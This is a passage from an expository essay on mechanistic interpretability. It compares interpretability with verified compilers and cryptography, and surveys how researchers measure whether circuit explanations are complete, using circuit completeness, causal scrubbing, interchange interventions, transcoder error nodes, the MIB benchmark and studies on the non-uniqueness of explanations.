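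Interpretability has a larger role in a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They suggest training a neural network on a task, using automated interpretability to extract the algorithm it learned, and rewriting that algorithm as ordinary code whose properties a computer can prove. This code would serve as the missing source program. The approach depends on the network having learned an algorithm short enough to extract.

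The main objection, which Andrew Dickson makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that a proof can only establish facts about symbols, and its relevance to the physical world depends on a model of that world, which may be wrong. The model may be good enough for simple machines, but Dickson thinks we are far from being able to build the models needed for the threats that worry people most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, someone would have to model what it could do inside a human body.

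Supporters can reply that a model need not be accurate as long as it is cautious. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and takes half a second to stop, and people nearby move at up to 3 metres per second. Nobody can predict where those people will walk, but the gap between a person and the robot can shrink by at most 2.5 metres while the robot is stopping. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes that close, it will stop before they can collide. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want the world model to represent its own uncertainty. Another safeguard is to compare the model's predictions with events as they happen, and hand control to a simple backup system when they diverge.

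This is a good answer for the robot, although the guarantee still depends on working sensors and brakes. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, which affects the world mostly through the people who read its answers. A cautious model of the world would have to include the possibility that a reader does almost anything in response to a text. The verifier would then have to reject every answer, which would make it safe but useless, like the compiler that rejects every program.

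CompCert's record gives some support to both sides. Where the proof applied, it eliminated a kind of error that years of testing had left in other compilers. The remaining errors were mostly at the boundary between the mathematical model and the machine. For CompCert this boundary was a few thousand lines of code and some processor manuals, and experts still made mistakes there. An AI system acting in the open world would have a far larger boundary.

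### Which parts of the comparison hold

Interpretability lacks an agreed statement of what an explanation must show. A stranger can check CompCert's proof or look for a flaw in Goldwasser and Micali's reduction, and everyone will agree on what counts as a flaw. Two interpretability researchers who disagree about whether a circuit fully explains a behaviour have no such statement to check it against. An agreed statement would also let them use explanations from sources they don't trust, including other AI systems, as long as they trusted the checker.

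A field can make progress without definitions, and the comparison is less fair when critics use it to suggest otherwise. Programmers relied on compilers for about a decade before researchers published the first correctness proof, in 1967, and that proof covered only arithmetic expressions. RSA came several years before Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security, and they could learn from the weaknesses of earlier schemes. Interpretability researchers now have a growing number of explanations that looked right but turned out to be incomplete, and these may prove just as useful.

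Cryptographers and compiler verifiers can design the schemes and compilers they prove things about, an advantage that better definitions won't give interpretability researchers. Goldwasser and Micali built a new encryption scheme when the existing ones failed to meet their standard. Leroy wrote most of CompCert in a style that made proofs easier, and accepted slightly slower compiled code than GCC produced with optimisation turned on. Interpretability researchers usually have to explain a network that somebody else trained to perform well, with no regard for how easy it would be to explain. So even with a perfect definition of a complete explanation, there might be no short explanation of that network that meets it.

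## How do researchers measure whether an explanation leaves something out?

Interpretability researchers test explanations by experiment, even without a definition of a complete one. They usually remove or scramble whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the network still behaves as before. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this idea to define three numerical criteria for a circuit, and reported that their own circuit failed the hardest version of one of them.

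### A circuit for finishing a sentence

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A person could do this by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. The researchers found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that seems to work in much the same way. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

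Their task score $F$ is the average, over many such sentences, of the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one. For the whole model $M$, $F(M) = 3.56$, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. To get $F(C)$, the score of the circuit $C$ alone, they ablated every head outside $C$, replacing its output with its average output over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score.

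Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. The researchers included the eight strongest of these heads in the circuit and named them backup name movers. They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work despite damage.

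To see why faithfulness misses such heads, suppose the small transformer has a main head and a backup head that contributes only when the main one is ablated. Let $F$ be the average score for the right answer minus the average score for the other 63.

| Heads left running | Score $F$ |
|---|---|
| Both | 4.0 |
| Main head only | 4.0 |
| Backup head only | 3.6 |
| Neither | 0 |

A researcher who proposes the main head as the whole circuit gets a faithfulness gap of zero, which is a perfect result. Circuit completeness is stricter. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, it requires

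$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$ and $M \setminus K$ is the model without $K$. If $K$ is the main head, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has its backup and scores 3.6. The gap of 3.6 shows that the circuit lacks something. Once the researcher adds the backup head, every gap is zero.

A circuit containing the whole model would pass both tests, so Wang and colleagues also required minimality. For each part $v$ of the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other parts for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. A third head that never affected the score would fail, but the backup head passes because removing it once the main head is gone lowers the score from 3.6 to 0.

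### Where the circuit failed

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and then whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps. They also ran a greedy search, which built up $K$ one piece at a time to make the gap as wide as possible. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score. The subsets it found mixed heads from several groups and usually made no obvious sense. The circuit did better on minimality, since every part changed the score by at least 1% of the original in some setting.

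They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the "negative" name movers, which push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's, probably because the effects of leaving out helpful and harmful heads partly cancelled out. Tests on random subsets and whole groups easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, though the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

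It is debatable whether a complete explanation needs the backup heads. On Craver and Kaplan's view, what is relevant depends on the question. Backup heads that stayed idle don't help explain why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John", but they explain most of what would happen if somebody disabled the name movers. Circuit completeness requires an explanation to cover the effects of disabling heads as well. That is right for an engineer who hopes to remove a behaviour by disabling its circuit, but arguably too strict for someone who only wants to know how the undamaged model works.

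The tests also covered less of the model than they seem to. Wang and colleagues left all of its MLPs intact. These layers process each position in the text separately and sit between the attention layers. When the researchers removed every MLP except the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit's score depends on parts that the explanation doesn't describe. The test sentences came from only 15 templates. When the researchers added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. They had used their circuit to predict this kind of failure, but they didn't fully understand how it happened. $F$ is also an average, so a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can still look faithful.

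Redundant parts are easy to miss when researchers test them one at a time. Suppose either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, as in a logical OR. Corrupting just one of them in a normal run doesn't change the answer, so both look irrelevant. But if a researcher starts from a fully corrupted run, restoring either part brings the answer back, so both look important. If the network needs both parts, as in a logical AND, these results are reversed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two kinds of experiment and uses them to tell OR and AND apart from "adders", in which each part contributes a share of the answer.

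Published circuits can also include unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six circuits and finds that, for two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

### What to put in place of a missing part

All these scores depend on what researchers substitute for the parts they remove. Besides zeros and averages, they can use the part's output on another input, which is called resampling. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a case where this choice determines the score. Suppose a part outside the circuit produces the same non-zero output on every input in the task, and later layers rely on it. Setting that output to zero may severely disrupt the model, so the circuit gets a very bad faithfulness score. Resampling changes nothing, because the output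 is the same on every input, and the same circuit gets a very good score.

Researchers disagree about the right score here because they disagree about what the circuit is supposed to explain. The constant output carries no information about the input, but the network doesn't work without it. *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's 2022 proposal for testing explanations, argues for resampling because people who call a part unimportant usually mean that it carries no relevant information. It adds that replacing outputs with zeros or averages can push a network into states it would never normally reach. A more cautious tester might choose whichever replacement does the most damage.

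Researchers who ablate a component by replacing its output with its average must still choose which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues avoided using the original task sentences because every one of them repeats a name. If a head signalled that a name was repeated, its average output over those sentences would still carry that signal, so the ablation would not remove it.

### Scrambling everything the explanation calls irrelevant

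A circuit test checks which parts of a network matter, but an explanation usually also describes what those parts compute. Causal scrubbing tests both. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the network. A program then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

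Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that reads three numbers. Suppose the explanation is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the two results into "at least one is above 3". According to the explanation, the third number and a part C are irrelevant. We run the network on (5, 6, 7). We may replace A's activation with the one it would have on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both above 3, but not with the one it would have on (2, 6, 7), since 2 is not above 3. We may give C its activation from any input. We work backwards from the output, making all such swaps at once and drawing a new random input for each branch. In one experiment, a single run combined pieces of up to 51 different inputs.

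If $L$ is the network's average error, or loss, the result is usually given as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where 100% means that the scrambled network does as well as the original, and 0% means that it does no better than some baseline. For a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance, the baseline was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels.

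In the researchers' existing account of that transformer, two heads check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. When the researchers also specified how the first two heads get their information, the explanation recovered 88% of the loss. It recovered 84% when they did this for the third head instead, and 72% when they did it for all three. The score fell because a more specific explanation allows more swaps, and so has more ways to be wrong. A score of 88% for a vague explanation may therefore be less impressive than 72% for a detailed one.

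They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in a model with two attention layers. The simple version, which many people had found convincing, recovered only 35% of the loss. It reached 86% after they let the heads compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one, allowed information through more pathways, and gave three earlier heads special treatment.

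An explanation can get a perfect score on this test without simplifying anything. Suppose the explanation is that every part of the network matters, and so does every detail of its activations. No swaps are then allowed, so the network runs exactly as before and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss, even though it is no simpler than the list of weights. Loss recovered can show that an explanation has left out something important for performance, but researchers also have to measure length to tell whether it has simplified anything. In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, who works on proofs about neural networks, proposes grading explanations on how accurate a guarantee they support and how short the proof of it is.

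An incomplete explanation can also score too well. A network might have a useful shortcut and another part that suppresses the shortcut when it would give wrong answers. If the test data contain only cases where the shortcut works, the suppressing part only lowers performance, and an explanation that omits it may appear to account for all of the network's performance. Similarly, if two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a part detects. Redwood Research suggest letting an adversary add details to an explanation to see whether the score changes, so that the explanation's author has to mention every mechanism that matters.

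The meaning of an intermediate score is also unclear. One author wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation that recovers 86% of the loss hasn't necessarily described 86% of the mechanism, since the last 14% might depend on most of the network. In a later review, an author said that the poor scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and recommended judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks instead. Another researcher replied that one explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a handmade version of the test.

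### Changing one step of a sum

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Researchers can learn more from a swap that should change the answer in a predictable way. Causal abstraction is based on such swaps, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change inside the network.

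Researchers test this with an interchange intervention. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates it with addition. The proposed algorithm adds the units, carries a one if necessary, and adds the tens. The researcher also proposes where the network stores the carry, such as in two particular directions in the activations at the second number.

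| Step | In the algorithm | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Run 30 + 47 | 0 + 7 is less than 10, so the carry is 0 | Record the activations that supposedly store the carry |
| Run 17 + 25 | 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42 | The network answers 42 |
| Run 17 + 25 again with the carry from 30 + 47 | The tens are now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 32 | Paste in the recorded activations and read the answer |

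If the network now answers 32, it has made exactly the mistake that the algorithm predicts. That is fairly strong evidence, because 32 is not the answer to either sum. The researcher repeats this for many pairs consisting of a base input $b$ and another input $c$, and reports how often the two agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c) \in D} \left[\, H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b) \,\right]$$

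Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $H$ is the algorithm, $X$ is the variable, $N$ is the network and $\Pi$ is the part of $N$ that supposedly stores $X$. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't.

In practice the carry did only moderately well. Mueller and colleagues got at most 65% agreement at the best layer in Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and at most 44% in Google's smaller Gemma-2 2B. The search may have failed to find the right directions, or these models may not carry ones at all. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for the second possibility, though from a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that Haiku adds by combining several rules of thumb. For example, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5, while other features estimate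 the rough size of the sum.

A researcher has to guess both the algorithm and where its variables are before running the test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong guesses may miss real causal structure. Mueller and colleagues discarded every pair of inputs in which the model got either one wrong, so an explanation can score perfectly without accounting for any of the model's failures. They note that a future version could try to explain those failures.

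A bigger limitation is that a causal abstraction can omit as much as its author likes. Mueller and colleagues tested a two-step algorithm for answering multiple-choice science questions. It finds the position of the right answer, then reads off the letter there. The best matches for the letter agreed with Llama 99% to 100% of the time, and the best matches for the position agreed 84% of the time. But the algorithm gets the position from a lookup table that lists the right position for every question, so it doesn't explain how the model knows any science. The experiment shows that the network has something like the proposed steps, but the result would be the same however much computation those steps leave unexplained.

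### Counting what a dictionary fails to explain

With methods based on learned dictionaries, researchers can measure more directly what an explanation misses. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation $x$ as an approximation $\hat{x}$, and the difference, $x - \hat{x}$, is its reconstruction error. Researchers can measure the size of this error even though they don't know what is in it.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the activations at one layer and is trained to predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones, using a few active features at a time. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where zero is a perfect copy. The error was 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers. Errors at each layer add up. When they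 replaced all the smaller model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, which were chosen from those the original completed correctly but without high confidence.

To explain a single prompt, the researchers therefore recorded everything the transcoder got wrong on that prompt and added it back as "error nodes". They also fixed each attention head's pattern to what it was in the original run. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how much each word, feature and error node contributes to the others and to the output, and measured how much of the influence passes through error nodes. Comparing outputs would not show what the explanation leaves out, because the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

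We can see how their two scores work in a tiny graph. Suppose 80% of the input to the output node comes from one feature and 20% from an error node. That feature gets 75% of its own input from words in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that we can trace all the way from the words to the output without meeting an error, which is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The graph completeness score, which is not the same thing as circuit completeness, is more forgiving. It looks at each node separately, takes the share of its input that doesn't come from errors, and averages these shares according to how much each node influences the output:

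$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78$$

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the replacement score was 0.61 and the graph completeness score was 0.80. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gave scores of 0.37 and 0.78 for the same prompt. The graph completeness scores are nearly equal, but single-layer transcoders produce longer chains of features, and each extra step can introduce another error. The researchers also prune graphs to make them readable. One graph had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 when pruned to 55.

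Some errors matter much more than their size suggests. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Other omissions don't appear in the scores. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended to it, which is the interesting part. The method takes attention patterns as given, so this gap produces no error node and lowers neither score.

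The scores also don't measure whether people have labelled the features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues report that they first labelled the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They discovered such mistakes only because they could check addition exhaustively, which they can't do for a concept like refusal.

A transcoder could reproduce every activation and still use a different mechanism from the original network. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the corrected model, made the corresponding changes in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over later layers. Like circuit completeness, this check compares the explanation with the network after researchers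 have intervened on both.

### A common benchmark

When every team chooses its own task, ablation method and score, nobody can tell which methods are better. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, is an attempt to fix this. Besides the tests of variables like the carry, it has a track for methods that find circuits, with four tasks and several models. It fixes the inputs that supply replacement activations and defines faithfulness as

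$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for two competing answers, $N$ is the whole network, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit gets 1 if it reproduces the network's preference exactly and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit.

A circuit's score $f$ can also exceed 1, because removing heads that make the right answer less likely may improve performance. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers had used "faithfulness" to mean both doing the task well and matching the model, including its faults. They therefore use two scores, each averaged over circuits of every size, from tiny ones to the whole network. The first averages $f$, and higher is better. The second averages $|1 - f|$, and 0 is best. The second is closer to what a complete explanation needs, since it penalises a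 circuit for outperforming the model.

| Method | Distance from model: names, GPT-2 small | Distance from model: hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Finding a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, resampling | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on inputs, resampling | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

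Attribution patching quickly estimates how much the model's answer would change if a researcher ablated each connection, and keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects. Integrated gradients make the estimates more accurate. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a connection inside a known circuit above one outside it, using a model that the researchers trained to contain that circuit. Random guessing would score 0.5.

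On the sentences about Mary and John, switching from mean ablation to resampling reduced the distance from 0.29 to 0.03. Part of this reduction is expected because the benchmark also uses resampling to score the circuits. On the known circuit, mean ablation did slightly better. That test used a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that the circuits that best reproduce a model's behaviour always best match its structure.

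A distance of 0.03 is also less impressive than it sounds. The average covers every circuit size up to the whole network, so circuits with fewer than a tenth of the connections make up only a tenth of the average. A method whose circuits failed completely with 2% of the connections and worked perfectly from 5% upwards would still score below 0.04.

The benchmark combines faithfulness and size, but it doesn't search for subsets that expose missing parts, as Wang and colleagues did. Redundancy still seems to cause problems. One method measures the exact effect of ablating each connection instead of estimating it. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small (lower is better), but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the best estimation methods scored 0.01 or 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and also that the effects of ablating connections one at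 a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

In one comparison, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables. The most successful method overall trained a set of directions for each variable.

Other teams soon improved on these results in a competition built on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the best ways to find circuits were to combine several methods and to filter out components whose contribution was unstable. Teams also got substantially better at locating variables by using nonlinear functions. This second improvement is harder to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible function may find almost any variable in almost any network.

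### Easier networks and newer tests

OpenAI researchers have tried to make networks easier to explain instead of improving the tests used to judge explanations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The remaining circuits were small enough for a person to trace connection by connection.

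This gives interpretability researchers some of the freedom that Leroy had when he wrote CompCert in a style that suited his proofs. But a sparser model performs worse than an ordinary one of the same size, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They still judged their circuits by ablation, so the questions about replacement values and backup parts apply to these networks too.

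Most circuit tests compare only two candidate answers, while a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, estimate which subgraph of a given size best approximates the full output. They find that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the most probable part of the distribution. A researcher who checked only the most probable tokens might stop at a small circuit and miss much of the computation behind the rest of the distribution.

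Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to look for circuits. One way to grade an agent is to compare its answer with a published circuit, but an agent that remembers the circuit can match it without doing any experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the GPT-2 small circuit written by OpenAI's model GPT-5. The description lists the main groups of heads and gives numbers for individual ones, although it wrongly credits the research to Anthropic. This grading method also lowers an agent's score if its experiments reveal a part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues missed, even though its answer is more complete.

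## Do these tests pick out one correct explanation?

Published circuits are an unreliable standard for checking interpretability methods, because nobody knows for certain that the circuits are right. Researchers can instead test their methods on a system whose workings they already know. If the methods recover the known design, that is some reason to trust them elsewhere.

### A chip that engineers already understood

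In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope, mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as a neuroscientist would treat an animal's behaviours.

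An engineer would explain the chip in layers. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on other parts, such as the registers, which store numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this a neuroscientist could work out from the data.

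In one experiment, Jonas and Kording used a form of ablation, which neuroscientists call lesioning. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether the system still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. All three games failed for 1,560 transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. Jonas and Kording describe it as grossly misleading to conclude that some of those 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails without it only if the game needs that operation.

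The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful. A few transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the examples had a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence one another correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were true, but nobody could have worked out from them how the chip fetches and decodes instructions.

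One objection is that a brain is not a processor, and Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising from one to the other. They also concede that games are a poor way to probe the chip. They simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing, and they think lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Another objection is that Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the program on the cartridge, which Jonas and Kording did not lesion, so damaging the chip could never have shown how either game works. A trained network, by contrast, has its task built into its weights.

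Interpretability researchers have other advantages, since they can choose their inputs freely and swap a particular value, such as the carry in a sum, instead of just disabling a part. The study therefore counts more heavily against single ablations and correlations than against interchange interventions. But a researcher who swaps values has to know what to look for. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them.

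*A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, suggests that the warning also applies to its own field, where research has produced a great deal of insight into development and disease but often no satisfying account of the mechanisms that regulate genes.

### Transformers with a known answer

A transformer is a fairer test for interpretability methods than a games console, and researchers can build transformers whose workings they know. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. The researchers then know which part performs each step and can check whether a method finds it. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in activation space, so a method that does well on its models may still fail on a network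 that represents features in superposition.

InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers, each trained so that chosen parts carry out the steps of a known algorithm. This training makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary network. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues uses a model of this kind for its test on a known circuit.

These models can show that a method misses a mechanism known to be there. They help less with a network nobody designed, because a method that finds the right answer in one network may find several answers in another.

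### Several explanations that all pass

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, a set of criteria for explanations provides identifiability if only one explanation can meet it. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability do this. They trained small networks on toy tasks so that they could check every candidate explanation.

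They distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did with the sentences about Mary and John. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and searches the network for activations that store its variables, as in the experiment on carrying a one. Neither strategy led to a single answer. With the first, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could match the same network perfectly under interchange interventions, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

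A network with four neurons shows how this can happen. Its inputs, $a$ and $b$, are each 0 or 1, and it should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each neuron adds a number to a total, and the network outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| Neuron | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P adds $a + b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q subtracts 2 if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| R adds 1 if only $a$ is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
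| S adds 1 if only $b$ is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 16 subsets of the four neurons, six still give the right answer on every input when we set the remaining neurons to zero. The two smallest are {P, Q} and {R, S}, which share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. The first checks that at least one digit is 1 and then rules out both being 1. The second checks separately for each way in which exactly one digit can be 1.

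Both small circuits fail Wang and colleagues' test of circuit completeness, because the network still answers correctly when we ablate either pair. The network contains both mechanisms, so each circuit is half of the right explanation, and this stricter test is enough to show that.

Interpreting P is a harder problem. Within the circuit {P, Q}, we could say that P detects whether at least one digit is 1, or that it counts how many are. Suppose we run the circuit on 0, 1 and paste in the value that P has on 1, 1. The total rises from 1 to 2, but the answer stays 1, and both interpretations predict that answer. No swap of P's or Q's value can distinguish the two interpretations if we look only at the answers. We can distinguish them by looking at the totals, but then we have chosen to explain the network more precisely, and a researcher who cares only about the answers has no reason to prefer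 counting.

One algorithm can also match a network in several places simply because one layer copies a value from another. For example, if one layer stores the carry and the next passes it on unchanged, swapping the value at either layer will produce the predicted mistake.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) had already described the first of these problems as an example of the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. It calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits.

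### Multiple circuits in language models

Toy networks might be unusual, so several teams looked for the same problem in language models in 2026. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and should predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. An automatic method that repeatedly deletes the least important connections from the full network produced 75 circuits from five models.

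The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, and were systematically larger for rare ones. But when Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, the connections that seemed special to one kind helped with the others too, so the differences don't show that the models have separate machinery for rare words. A core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated runs on the same kind of token also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues think that the models contain redundant paths, and that small differences in the data determine which ones the method deletes.

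Makou and colleagues' tests may have been too weak to detect separate machinery. To check, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Using the same procedure, they then found that the circuits differed in both structure and function. This makes the negative result on the copying task more convincing, though they did not look for differences between individual features within a component.

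Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tried different defensible options for seven choices that a researcher has to make when finding and testing a circuit, and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of one task can overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples. Its explanation is that a model may use several mechanisms for what a person would call one task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing some examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit.

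When two circuits differ, a researcher can't tell from their structure whether they are two samples of one mechanism, two real mechanisms, or a product of the method. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs, as Makou and colleagues did, is a good start. If both work equally well on all the inputs, there is little reason to think the model switches between them.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied groups of individual neurons, using questions that require an intermediate answer. For example, to answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*, a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. For each of about ten such questions per model, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on only the first part of the question. In most cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above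 the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. He also looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the model's preference. Among the questions where the full group worked, he found such pairs in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These pairs seemed rarer when the model was more confident of the original answer, although he chose the cut-off for confidence after looking at some of the data.

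Reporting one small group as "the Simba neurons" would leave out other groups that could have the same effect. But the experiment doesn't show that either group normally produces the answer. A strong enough intervention on any of several parts of a network may change its answer, even if only one of those parts usually determines it.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The search for an algorithm's variables has a deeper problem, which depends on how researchers are allowed to search. A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so they use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to store the variable. The researchers replace those numbers with the ones from another input, reverse the map to get an ordinary activation, and let the network finish its calculation.

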